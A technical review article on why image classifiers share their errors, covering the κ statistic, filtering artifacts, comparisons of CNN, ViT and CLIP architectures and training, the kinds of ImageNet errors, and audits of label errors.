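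They then compared eleven very different models, including a ViT and CLIP, and found that 46.0% of the images were trivial and 11.5% impossible. The paper's text allows one exception per image, so an image that ten of the eleven models get right can count as trivial. The shares on which all eleven agreed may therefore be lower, and the figures are not strictly comparable with those for unanimous groups. Even so, more than half of the images hardly distinguished between models with different architectures and training.

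When people were shown one trivial and one impossible image, they picked the harder one 81.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the difficulty must be visible in the pictures. But because the pairs came from the two extremes, we can infer little about whether people could rank the images in between.

Meding and colleagues conclude that the uneven difficulty of the images produces much of the agreement and hides real differences between models. When they removed the trivial and impossible images and recalculated κ, it fell, and in many pairs of models it dropped to near zero.

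### How uneven difficulty raises κ

The first part of this inference is mathematically sound. Suppose each image has its own probability θ of being classified correctly, which is the same for every model, and the models' answers are otherwise independent. If p is the models' average accuracy, then for any two of them

κ = variance of θ / [p(1 − p)]

If every image has θ = 0.7, the variance is zero and so is κ. If 70% of the images have θ = 1 and the other 30% have θ = 0, the variance takes its largest value, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and κ is 1. Accuracy is 70% in both cases. The models never influence each other, so the agreement comes entirely from differences between images.

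A κ of 0.7 requires the variance in difficulty across images to be 70% of its maximum, so most images must be very easy or very hard. Meding and colleagues likewise needed a U-shaped distribution of difficulty to fit their data, with many images at both ends and few in the middle.

A rough calculation with such a distribution comes close to the observed shares. If average accuracy is 70%, κ is 0.7, and θ follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1), the curve is U-shaped, with parameters of about 0.30 and 0.13. Thirteen models would then all be right on about 50% of the images and all be wrong on about 13%, compared with the observed 48.2% and 14.3%.

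But a good fit doesn't show why the images are easy or hard. θ is low for a cow on a beach if every network relies on the background, and it is also low for a cow that is only a few blurred pixels. "The images differ in difficulty" and "the models share a strategy" can therefore describe the same fact, and we need outside evidence to separate them. The human experiment suggests that people can see some of the difficulty, and the AdaBoost experiment suggests that some of it is specific to neural networks.

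### What removing the unanimous images does to κ

The second part of the inference, that the extreme images hide differences between models, is based on the fall in κ after those images are removed. But removing images on which the models agree lowers κ by itself. With two models, for example, discarding every image that both get right or both get wrong leaves only disagreements, and κ is −1 if each model is right on half of the remaining images.

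For a larger group, suppose that M models each have a 50% chance of being right on every image, independently of one another, so that κ is 0. Two of them agree on half of the images, and all M agree on a share u = 1/2^(M−1). After the unanimous images are gone, the two models agree on (1/2 − u)/(1 − u) of the rest. Each is still right half the time, so the expected agreement is still 1/2, and

κ = −u / (1 − u) = −1 / (2^(M−1) − 1)

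| Models in the group | κ after removing unanimous images |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.33 |
| 5 | −0.07 |
| 11 | −0.001 |

With eleven models, the effect is negligible. Allowing one exception per image changes it only to about −0.008, and raising the models' accuracy to 80% while removing only unanimous images gives about −0.02. If the models' errors were independent before filtering, the filter could not have distorted the result much.

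But the errors were far from independent, because the images differ so much in difficulty. A more realistic example has eleven equally accurate models and a U-shaped distribution of θ that roughly reproduces the published shares. With a beta distribution with parameters 0.69 and 0.31, 47% of the images are trivial (at least ten models are right) and 11% are impossible (at most one is right), compared with the published 46.0% and 11.5%. In this example, no model is better than another at any particular kind of image, so the models differ only by luck.

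| Images used | κ between two models |
|---|---|
| All images | 0.50 |
| Images of middling difficulty, chosen by eleven other models | 0.22 |
| Images of middling difficulty, chosen by the eleven models themselves | 0.10 |

Most of the fall in κ occurs because the remaining images are more alike in difficulty, so difficulty produces less agreement, whichever models are used to choose the images. This supports the claim by Meding and colleagues that the easiest and hardest images account for much of κ.

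The further fall from 0.22 to 0.10 occurs because the images are filtered using the answers of the same models being compared. On an image of medium difficulty, ten or eleven of the eleven models will sometimes be right by luck. The filter then discards the image as trivial, which removes its contribution to the measured agreement. The effect is much larger here than in the calculation with independent models because uneven difficulty makes near-unanimous answers more common, even on images that are not extremely easy or hard.

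A κ close to zero after filtering is therefore not strong evidence that the models use different strategies. In the example, κ falls to about 0.1 even though the eleven models differ only by chance. The example assumes a particular curve and equal accuracy, so we can't use it to work out what κ to expect for the real models.

Unequal accuracy also caps κ for the eleven real models, and removing images on which the models agree widens the gap between their accuracies. Suppose one model is right on 80% of all images and another on 70%, and both are right on the trivial 46.0% and wrong on the impossible 11.5%. On the remaining 42.5%, their accuracies are 80% and 56%. The gap grows from 10 points to almost 24, and the highest possible κ falls from 0.74 to 0.49. After filtering, some pairs may have a low κ mainly because one model is more accurate than the other.

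A comparison with retrained copies of the same network would be more informative. If two copies of a ResNet still had a clearly higher κ on the remaining images than a ResNet and a ViT of equal accuracy, the architecture or its training would have to explain the difference. If all pairs had a similar κ, chance would be enough to explain any small differences between them.

### Choosing the images with a separate group of models

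A cleaner test would split the models into two groups, use one to select the images, and calculate κ only within the other. Chance agreements in the second group would then not affect which images are kept. κ would still fall because the selected images would be more similar in difficulty, but that is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Both groups should contain CNNs and ViTs, because if the images were selected using only CNNs, the result might reflect what is hard for a CNN.

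Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used one group of models to choose images and tested another group on them, though for a different purpose. The first group was 66 CNNs and ViTs trained with ImageNet labels. All of them got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 validation images wrong, or 3.8%, close to the 4.7% that all 66 models of 2019 got wrong. The second group was 36 models trained in other ways. Of these, 22 learned from images paired with text, and 14 trained on up to billions of images before learning the ImageNet categories.

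| Images | Average accuracy of the 36 other models |
|---|---|
| All validation images | 79% |
| At least 40 of the 66 models fail | 28% |
| At least 50 of the 66 models fail | 22% |
| All 66 models fail | 7% |

The best of the 36 models was right on only 13% of the images that all 66 models in the first group had missed. These images were chosen without using the 36 models' results, so the selection can't explain their failure. Images that every model in one group misses are mostly missed by another group too, even one trained on very different data. However, 61% of these images are mislabelled, so much of the shared failure has little to do with how hard the pictures are to recognise.

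Guo measured accuracy on the hardest images but did not calculate κ for images of medium difficulty. The experiment therefore confirms that some images are impossible for both groups, but doesn't show whether models still agree more than expected by chance once those images are removed.

In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) looked for images that produce similar internal activations in different models. Two networks can hold the same information in different coordinates, so the researchers first rotated each model's activations to fit a common template. They then scored each new image by the average similarity between all pairs of models, with a high score meaning that the models represent the image in much the same way.

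These scores, calculated separately for a group of CNNs and a group of transformers, were highly correlated between the two groups. If CNNs differ from one another in how they represent an image, transformers tend to differ from one another on it too. Scores from untrained networks were largely uncorrelated with those from trained ones, so the pattern comes from learning and is not built into the architectures or the images.

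Saha and colleagues also found that the scores rose with a measure of difficulty adapted from Meding and colleagues. The adapted measure counts how many models give an image the same label, whether or not the label is correct, so an image that every model gives the same wrong label rates as high as one that every model gets right. The result links similar activations to similar answers, but it doesn't show that models represent the impossible images differently from one another.

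The scores had no significant relationship with how well people remember an image, how consistently they name the object in it or how easily they recognise it. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 81.4% in the earlier experiment, because participants there compared images from the two extremes and judged which a network would find harder. The three human measures cover the whole range and don't involve that judgement. People may be good at spotting the images that models fail on, even if smaller differences in difficulty for models don't match those for people.

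*Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?* (2025) varies difficulty on purpose instead of inferring it from the models' answers. It uses generated images of subjects such as a golden retriever, at three levels of difficulty for attributes such as colour, texture, viewpoint and size. It tests a ResNet, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, each in an ordinary version and a CLIP version. All six models became less accurate as the level rose. Texture, style and viewpoint were the most difficult attributes, particularly at the hardest level. These average accuracies show that the same changes make images harder for all six models, but not whether the models fail on the same individual images.

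## Eighty-two models compared: architecture, training objective and training data

Most of the models compared so far learned from ImageNet labels, so their agreement may come from shared training as much as from the images. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) varied the training, comparing 82 ImageNet classifiers to find which differences between two models make their errors differ.

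### Five kinds of difference

The researchers compared every model with the same ordinary ResNet-50, which is right on 76.5% of the ImageNet validation images. They sorted the other models by how they differ from it:

- **Random start:** the same network, trained again from different initial weights.
- **Hyperparameters:** much the same network with different training settings, such as the size of each weight update.
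- **Architecture:** a different design, such as a DenseNet or a ViT, still trained on ImageNet labels.
- **Objective:** a different training task on the same photographs.
- **Dataset:** training on a different and usually much larger collection of images.

The main analysis includes only the 50 models with an accuracy of 74–78%, because otherwise a pair could disagree just because one model is more accurate. Of these, 26 differ in hyperparameters and 17 in architecture, but only four in dataset and two in objective.

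For each pair, the researchers calculated error inconsistency, the share of images that only one of the two models gets right. For two models with 76% accuracy and independent errors, it would be 2 × 0.76 × 0.24, or about 0.36. Error inconsistency is 1 minus the observed agreement in the formula for κ, so the two measures are closely related:

κ = 1 − (error inconsistency / error inconsistency expected by chance)

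The table shows the published results and the κ values calculated from them. The last column gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 and the other model when they answer together.

| Compared with ResNet-50 | Kind of difference | Error inconsistency | κ | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-50 | Random start | 0.085 | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| 26 ResNets with other settings | Hyperparameters | 0.085–0.113 | 0.70–0.77 | 76.7–77.5% |
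| 16 other CNNs | Architecture | 0.103–0.127 | 0.64–0.71 | 77.5–79.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Architecture | 0.147 | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny | Objective | 0.125 | 0.66 | 77.9% |
| SimCLR | Objective | 0.128 | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-S/16 | Dataset | 0.125 | 0.65 | 79.7% |
| CLIP-S | Dataset | 0.169 | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | Dataset | 0.214 | 0.40 | 83.2% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | Dataset | 0.230 | 0.37 | 83.4% |

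Like CLIP, ALIGN learned to match web pictures with their captions. "Zero-shot" means the model never trained on ImageNet's labels. It receives the names of the 1,000 categories as text and picks the name that best matches the picture.

Two copies of the ResNet-50 trained separately disagree on 8.5% of the images. Replacing one copy with another CNN raises this by about two to four percentage points, and replacing it with ViT-B/16 raises it by about six. The ViT's errors therefore differ more from the ResNet's than any of the 16 other CNNs' errors do, but the ViT and the ResNet still share most of their errors. Even ALIGN disagrees with the ResNet on far fewer images than a model whose errors were independent would.

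With 50,000 images, the sampling error of these values is about 0.002, so the choice of images can't explain the larger gaps, but the choice of models might. Only one ViT differs from the ResNet in architecture alone. The study also includes only one retrained ResNet-50, so we don't know how much the values would change with another training run.

### From different errors to a better ensemble

The ResNet-50 and ALIGN have accuracies of 76.5% and 75.5%, but combining them gives 83.4%. Combining the ResNet-50 with a retrained copy gives only 77.3%.

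The researchers combined two models by averaging their scores for each category. When only one model is right, the combined prediction depends largely on which model is more confident. They first calibrated each model by dividing its scores by a constant, chosen so that its confidence better matched how often it was right. Without this step, a wrong but overconfident model could determine the combined prediction.

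Different errors help in two ways. They raise oracle accuracy, which for a pair with accuracies p1 and p2 equals (p1 + p2 + error inconsistency) / 2. The ensemble also comes closer to that figure:

| Added to ResNet-50 | Oracle accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 77.3% | 20% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 78.9% | 37% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 87.5% | 83.4% | 63% |

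The possible gain here is the oracle accuracy minus the ResNet's own 76.5%. An average can in principle exceed oracle accuracy, because it can be right when both models are wrong, for instance if both rank the correct category second. The average was right on about 1% of the images that the ResNet and its retrained copy both got wrong, and on about 7% of those that the ResNet and CLIP-S both got wrong.

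A weak model can improve an ensemble if its errors are different enough from those of the other models. Combining the ResNet-50 with a zero-shot version of CLIP that had only 63% accuracy raised accuracy to about 78%, slightly more than combining it with the retrained copy did. Adding only models below 78% accuracy to one with 82.9% produced an ensemble with 86.7% accuracy. Mania and colleagues had found in 2019 that accurate models rarely misclassify images that weaker ones classify correctly, but their models were all trained in similar ways.

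### Which images each model is good at

The ensemble with ALIGN captures more of the possible gain because of differences in the models' confidence. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues examined three pairs of models and found that neither the ResNet-50 nor its retrained copy was clearly more confident when the two disagreed. But when the ResNet-50 and CLIP-S disagreed, the correct model was often the more confident one.

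CLIP-S also did better on human-made objects, while the ResNet did better on nature. The researchers suspect that this difference comes from CLIP's training pictures, which its makers collected separately from ImageNet and in a very different way.

The third pair differed in architecture. It consisted of a ResNet and EfficientNet-B3, which was also more accurate, at 80.9%. These two models specialised more than the two ResNets did, but not in particular classes. Both are CNNs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a ViT trained on the same photographs would specialise by class.

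*Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (2023) used a similar method on many more pairs of pretrained models. In every pair, each model was right on some images that the other got wrong, and these images tended to come from classes with related meanings. The models in a pair could differ in several ways at once, so this doesn't show that architecture alone produces this specialisation.

Knowing each model's specialty adds little accuracy. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues gave the ResNet more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on human-made ones, accuracy rose only from 80.42% to 80.45%, a gain of fewer than 15 images. The models' calibrated confidence already contained most of the information about their specialties.

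### What each step really changes

Most of the five kinds of difference change several things at once, so their order is not a reliable ranking of causes. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that a new objective often comes with a different architecture and different settings. A new dataset comes with whichever objective, architecture and settings work best on it.

Comparing individual models helps to separate the causes. SimCLR first learned without labels, by matching altered versions of the same ImageNet photograph. Its error inconsistency with the ResNet was 0.128, about the same as that of the most different CNNs and lower than the ViT's. But SimCLR was then trained further on ImageNet labels, which may have made its errors more like the ResNet's. The other model in this group, DeiT-Tiny, is a small ViT and also learned partly by imitating another network.

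More training data did not always make errors more different either. ViT-S/16, trained on the labels of the full ImageNet collection with its more than 20,000 categories, had an error inconsistency of 0.125, compared with 0.147 for ViT-B/16, which used only the standard 1,000 categories. Both learned from ImageNet labels, so the larger dataset seems to have added little.

A dataset that differs more from ImageNet may have a larger effect even when the objective stays the same. BiT was trained on the labels of JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its κ with the ResNet-50 was 0.51, compared with 0.66 for EfficientNet-B3, which was trained only on ImageNet. BiT was also two percentage points more accurate than EfficientNet-B3, but this difference lowers the maximum possible κ only slightly.

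The final classifier also affects which errors a model makes. Fitting a new final layer to ALIGN using ImageNet labels reduced its error inconsistency with the ResNet-50 from 0.230 to 0.168. Its accuracy rose to 84.7%, which lowers the maximum possible κ, yet κ increased from 0.37 to 0.47. Part of the zero-shot model's unusual error pattern therefore comes from not having learned ImageNet's labelling conventions.

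The evidence supports a tentative ranking for ordinary photographs:

1. Changing the objective and the dataset together makes the largest difference, especially if the model never learns from ImageNet labels.
2. Replacing a CNN with a ViT makes a moderate difference.
3. Switching to another CNN, or changing only the objective, makes a small one.
4. A new random start or different training settings make the smallest.

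Training on a very different dataset with the same objective may rank near the top, but the evidence comes mainly from BiT. Evidence for the effect of changing only the objective also comes from very few models. The first-place result is better supported, and architecture can't explain it, because ALIGN's image network is an EfficientNet, a type of CNN. The two models whose errors differ most are both CNNs. Training data also mattered more than architecture on most of the distorted images.

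### Does the objective shape representations too?

If training matters more than architecture for errors, it may also matter more for the representations inside the networks. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) examined this with 64 models, 24 CNNs and 40 transformers. It grouped them by three kinds of training objective: learning from labels, from images alone (self-supervised learning), and from images with text.

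They measured the similarity of every pair of models with CKA on 23 datasets, including photographs of flowers, satellite images and medical images. For any two datasets, they calculated how strongly the similarities on one correlated with those on the other. A high correlation means that the pairs of models most alike on flowers are also most alike on satellite images.

The correlation averaged 0.76. It was highest among self-supervised models and lowest between models trained with labels and models trained on images with text. CNNs and transformers did not differ significantly, though pairs that mixed the two had slightly less consistent similarities. The models formed visible groups by training objective but no obvious groups by architecture.

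As a check, the researchers compared six models: a ResNet-50 and a large ViT for each kind of objective. The pattern was much the same for both architectures. But training data remain a problem, as in the 2021 study. None of the models that learned from images with text had trained on ImageNet, and only those models had trained on the largest collections.

To isolate the effect of the training data, Ciernik and colleagues compared two versions of four CNN designs, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. The similarities were more consistent among the places-trained versions, so the subject of the training images matters even when architecture and objective stay the same.

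Newer studies disagree about how much architecture matters. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) calls architectural family the main predictor of similar representations. In its comparison, transformers trained in very different ways, including an ordinary ViT and CLIP, formed one tight group and CNNs a looser one. *MOSAIC* (2026) found that, among models trained on microscope images of tissue, a shared training objective predicted similarity more consistently than a shared architecture. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found that none of five factors (architecture, training objective, training data, model size and accuracy) explained which features recur across 162 models. These studies use different models and ask somewhat different questions, so they don't settle which factor matters most.

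*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tests the effect of the objective more cleanly, because it keeps the architecture and data fixed. It compares pairs of small ViTs trained on chest X-rays from different random starts. For each image, it finds the other images that each model represents as most similar, then measures how many of them the two models share. The overlap was about 6% for models trained on labels and 41–65% for models trained with other objectives. The objective can therefore have a very large effect on representations.

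Even so, models trained on labels don't necessarily make unusually different errors. The retrained ResNet-50 in the 2021 study also learned from labels, and its error inconsistency was nearly the lowest of all. The two studies use different images, but they show why similar representations are a poor substitute for similar errors. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared CKA with error consistency directly for six models and found little correlation. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet despite having dissimilar representations. Within single datasets, however, Xu and colleagues found mostly strong correlations between error similarity and activation similarity, so the relationship seems to depend on the models and images.

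### Birds, faces and chest X-rays

Architecture may still matter for ensembles. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers and found that ensembles benefit from architectures with distinct components. But the benefit varies by task.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, tested a ResNet-50, a ViT and a Vision Mamba on three tasks. Mamba processes image patches in sequence and keeps a running summary, instead of comparing every patch with every other as a ViT does. All three networks were pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers also tested a second ViT, freezing almost all its weights and training little more than the final layer. They combined two models by averaging the models' probabilities.

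| Accuracy | Birds (200 species) | Facial expressions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.48% | 96.32% | 78.50% |
| ViT | 87.59% | 97.85% | 81.31% |
| Mamba | 84.31% | 97.24% | 63.55% |
| Frozen ViT | 83.71% | 70.17% | 73.83% |
| ResNet-50 + ViT | 87.57% | 99.08% | 81.31% |
| ResNet-50 + Mamba | 82.19% | 99.29% | 64.49% |
| ViT + Mamba | 88.51% | 99.18% | 77.57% |
| ViT + frozen ViT | 88.68% | 99.08% | 80.37% |

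Adding the ResNet to the ViT reduced the errors on facial expressions from 21 to 9 out of 980 images but did not improve the results on birds. Stefani and colleagues conclude that a CNN's local features and a ViT's global context complement each other on faces but less so on birds.

The two ViTs cast doubt on this explanation, because combining them improved accuracy on both faces and birds without a second architecture. On faces, they were together exactly as accurate as the ResNet and the ViT, even though the frozen ViT was only 70% accurate on its own. On birds, they were the best pair.

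The lack of a gain on birds doesn't prove that the ResNet and the ViT share their errors either. Given their accuracies, they could disagree on between 3% and 28% of the images, and the study doesn't report the actual figure. Overconfidence may also have prevented a gain. The ResNet and Mamba were less accurate together on birds than either was alone, which can happen when the wrong model is too confident. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues calibrated their models before combining them, but Stefani and colleagues averaged the probabilities without calibrating them.

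The study also compared heatmaps that mark the parts of an image that most influenced each prediction. The ResNet and ViT heatmaps were similar on birds (correlation 0.74) and faces (0.70), but much less so on X-rays (0.22). These similarities don't match the gains from combining the two models, which appeared only on faces. The X-ray results are too imprecise to support much of a conclusion, because the test set has only 107 images and a single image changes the score by almost a percentage point.

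### Same training data, and the lack of evidence on hybrids

A fair test of architecture would train every design on the same data with equal care and then compare errors image by image. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) came close to this, though with an unusual kind of image. Its models classified each pixel of an aerial picture of farmland as one of 16 kinds of land cover. The picture records 204 narrow bands of light instead of the usual three colours.

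The ten classifiers included CNNs, a transformer, a ConvNeXt, a Mamba-type model and older methods such as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The researchers gave each classifier 90 tuning trials and trained it five times with different random seeds. They also kept training and test pixels apart, because neighbouring pixels in a field are nearly identical and can make a test too easy.

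All ten classifiers misclassified the same 1,156 pixels in all five runs, about 3% of the 39,191 test pixels. In one run, mistaking one particular class for another accounted for 83% of the wrong answers on the pixels that every classifier missed. The two classes never lie next to each other in the scene, so blurred borders between fields can't explain this confusion. Half of the classifiers used only the light from a single pixel and the others also used its neighbours, but both groups failed on the same pixels. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the light from the two classes is too similar for any of the ten to separate.

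The shared errors here seem to come from the data, not from a common architecture. But all ten classifiers were trained on the same small part of one scene, so the experiment can't show whether other training data would have helped. Pixels with 204 bands are also very different from photographs, where shape and background provide many more cues.

Researchers have hardly studied error overlap in hybrids. None of the 82 models in the 2021 study combines convolution with attention between patches. Xu and colleagues included MaxViT in their work on distorted images but counted it as a ViT, so their averages don't measure hybrids as a group. Mahner and colleagues included three hybrids among their 162 models but compared representations, not errors.

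*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) came closest to the necessary experiment. It trained MaxViT, five CNNs, a ViT and a Swin on the same data, with the same number of passes through the data and nearly the same recipe, though the transformers used a different learning rate. One of the datasets was Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes and 10,000 test images. The study examined whether each network tends to confuse classes that its own final layer represents as similar, but did not compare errors between networks. It therefore remains unknown whether MaxViT fails on the same images as CNNs, the same images as ViTs, or both. The predictions of these eight networks would be enough to calculate κ and misclassification agreement for every pair, although separating the effect of architecture from chance would also require retrained copies of each network.

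## What the shared ImageNet mistakes consist of, and when the label is wrong

To learn what the shared failures look like, someone has to examine the images, because error consistency (κ) does not show this. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) did so in *When does dough become a bagel?* for a vision transformer with three billion weights, using 20,000 ImageNet validation images for which earlier researchers had listed several valid labels where necessary. The model was right on 96.3% of them, and a panel of five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes.

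The panel decided that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the model's answer was correct or debatable or the label itself was faulty. The reviewers sorted the other 378 into four categories:

- **Fine distinctions (64.0%):** the model confuses two similar classes, such as two breeds of dog.
- **Objects outside the label set (14.3%):** the picture shows something that is not among the 1,000 classes, and the model picks a similar class. It called a chinchilla a hamster, for example.
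- **Context (13.8%):** the model names something that often appears in such a scene but is missing from this one, such as a desktop computer on a desk with a monitor and a mouse.
- **Unusual examples (7.9%):** the object is untypical of its class, such as a stove that looks like a laundry hamper.

Reviewers rated 41% of the 378 mistakes as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knows the classes. A second leading model made a similar mix of mistakes.

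### Sorting the errors of 962 models automatically

Expert review is too slow for comparing architectures. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, therefore wrote a program that sorts errors into much the same categories, and ran it on 962 models, including CNNs, transformers and hybrids. It applies a series of checks to each error, from the mildest explanation to the most serious, and stops at the first one that fits:

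1. **Overlapping classes.** ImageNet has a class called "tusker" for animals with tusks. If a model answers "tusker" for an African elephant, the answer counts as correct.
2. **Several valid labels.** A picture labelled "ox" may also show a barn and a fence. Either of those answers counts as correct too.
3. **Fine distinctions.** The researchers sorted most of the classes by hand into 161 groups that an untrained person could confuse, such as one that contains both the cornet and the French horn. An answer from the same group as a valid label is a fine-grained error.
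4. **Objects outside the label set.** The program finds the ten training images that CLIP represents as most similar to the picture. If any of them belongs to the same group as the model's answer, the picture probably shows something of that kind. CLIP then scores a list of possible names, some of which are not ImageNet classes. If one of those scores highest, the program concludes that the object has no ImageNet label.
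5. **Unusual examples.** The program looks the image up in the list that Vasudevan and colleagues' panel compiled.
6. **Context.** The researchers extracted 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in more than one image. If the answer and a valid label form such a pair, the program blames the context. One model answered "ski" for a person in a ski mask in the Alps, with no skis in sight.
7. **Unexplained failures.** Whatever remains is the most serious category.

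The first two checks identify answers that differ from the label but aren't mistakes. Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Among the real mistakes, confusing similar classes accounted for up to 88% on organisms and up to 50% on artefacts (human-made objects). Context explained up to 15% of the best models' mistakes on artefacts, a much larger share than on organisms.

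Top-1 accuracy strongly predicted how a model's errors divided among these types, across architectures, model sizes and training sets. As accuracy rises, the share of unexplained failures falls, and for artefacts it falls about three times as fast once top-1 accuracy passes 80%. The abstract extends the claim to every error type, but in the detailed results, performance on unusual examples did not correlate strongly with overall accuracy.

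To compare architectures more closely, Peychev and colleagues selected accurate models trained on at least 50 million images. This left 28 CNNs, all ConvNeXt models, and 79 transformers. The two groups differed only slightly. As accuracy rose, the share of unexplained failures fell a little faster for the transformers on organisms and for the CNNs on artefacts.

The researchers suspect that ConvNeXts rely more on texture, which helps distinguish similar species. If a model makes fewer mild errors on animals, serious errors make up a larger share of its remaining errors, even if it makes no more of them in total. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the two groups of models also differed in training.

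The program's categories are only partly reliable. Of the 378 mistakes that the panel had sorted by hand, it left 62 unexplained and matched the panel's category on 73% of the rest. It matched on 192 of 242 mistakes involving fine distinctions, but on only 7 of 52 involving context. Context errors are the most likely to come from shortcuts, so the program's figures are weak evidence about whether CNNs and transformers use the same shortcuts.

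### Sixteen ways in which a picture can be unusual

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, classified the pictures instead of the wrong answers. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class and marked what made it different. They could choose among sixteen factors:

- the object's pose, colour, pattern, texture, shape or subcategory (a minivan among cars, for example)
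- an object that looks smaller or larger than usual, or that the frame cuts off
- another object or a person in front of it, or other prominent objects beside it
- a different background, brighter or darker lighting, or a different style, such as a sketch

For most of their analysis, the researchers kept only the main factor for each image. They then calculated an error ratio for each model and factor:

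error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means the model fails twice as often as usual. A ViT that got 16% of all images wrong had ratios between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, blocked objects and subcategory, so it got about a third of those images wrong.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues analysed 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses regardless of architecture, training objective or amount of data. The models had the most trouble with unusual textures, unusual subcategories and blocked objects, and little trouble with pose, colour and background. The ViT's weaknesses followed the same general pattern as a ResNet-50's, but it had less trouble with texture (about 2.1, compared with 2.48 for the ResNet-50), multiple objects and style.

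These differences are weak evidence about architecture because the ViT was trained on a larger version of ImageNet and was more accurate overall. In addition, multiple objects were the main factor in only 41 images and style in only 44, so a single image changes the ViT's error ratio by about 0.15.

A controlled experiment in the same work shows that training can change the kinds of errors a given architecture makes. The researchers trained ResNet-50 repeatedly and varied only how strongly they altered the training images. Stronger random cropping made the network more robust to unusual poses and partly visible objects, but less robust to unusual subcategories. Stronger colour changes made it more robust to differences in colour and brightness, but less robust to unusual poses.

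### Similar profiles can hide different errors

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) seems to contradict these results. Its abstract lists types of mistakes among the ways models of similar accuracy differ. The paper compares a ConvNeXt and a ViT of nearly equal size, each in a version trained on ImageNet labels and a CLIP version trained on 400 million captioned web images.

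| | ConvNeXt, labels | ViT, labels | ConvNeXt, CLIP | ViT, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 85.5% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Overall error ratio on ImageNet-X | 1.43 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Shape bias | 33.3% | 39.8% | 45.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on computer-generated images | 32.2% | 29.4% | 27.0% | 25.2% |
| Accuracy after enlarging the image three times | 68.5% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 36.1% |

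The error ratios hardly differ between architectures with the same training. Between the two label-trained models, only the ratios for style and for objects blocked by a person differed noticeably. The ratios differ more between models trained on labels and models trained on captions, so on this measure the paper's results agree with those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues.

The lower error ratios of the CLIP models don't mean that they make fewer errors. A model that fails on 33% of all images and has a ratio of 1.19 fails on 39% of the unusual ones, compared with 21% for a model that fails on 14.5% of all images and has a ratio of 1.45.

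Differences between the architectures appear when images are altered. On enlarged images, the label-trained ConvNeXt is almost 14 percentage points more accurate than the label-trained ViT, so it must get at least 6,850 validation images right that the ViT gets wrong. Shape bias also differs, but which architecture has more of it depends on the training. Among the largest CLIP models that Vishniakov and colleagues tested, the ConvNeXt had a shape bias of 67.0% and the ViT 58.5%. The researchers used existing models, so they could not train each pair identically.

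Two models can have the same weaknesses and still make different errors. Texture is the main factor in 283 ImageNet-X images. If two equally accurate models each fail on 100 of them, they have the same error ratio for texture, even if they have none of those failures in common. Factors describe the image rather than the network's reasoning, so a high error ratio for texture shows that objects with unusual texture are hard for the network, but it may have failed for some other reason.

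Inferring similar error profiles from shared errors is safer than the reverse, because two equally accurate models that fail on nearly the same images must have similar profiles. In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' comparison, the retrained ResNets and the ViT shared most of their errors with the original ResNet-50. We would therefore expect such models to have similar profiles, and finding that they do adds little independent evidence of a shared cause.

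Some of the shared weaknesses may come from wrong labels rather than from the models. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared the original ImageNet labels with corrected ones and found that the original labels were least accurate on the same factors that gave the best models trouble. For example, a picture of an object with an unusual texture is more likely to have a wrong label, and every model that recognises the object is then marked wrong.

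### How many ImageNet labels are wrong

Many wrong labels come from the way ImageNet's makers collected the pictures. They searched the web for a class name and then asked people whether the results showed that class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label can look plausible until one sees the alternatives. For example, one picture labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus.

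Researchers have since checked the validation labels in several ways:

| Audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | Five crowd workers per image judged labels proposed by models | 15.7% of original labels wrong, by Guo's calculation |
| *Pervasive Label Errors*, 2021 | Crowd workers checked labels that an algorithm had flagged | 5.83% wrong |
| Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022 | Five experts checked one model's apparent mistakes | 44% of 676 were not clear mistakes |
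| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | Trained annotators labelled every image from scratch | About 12% wrong |

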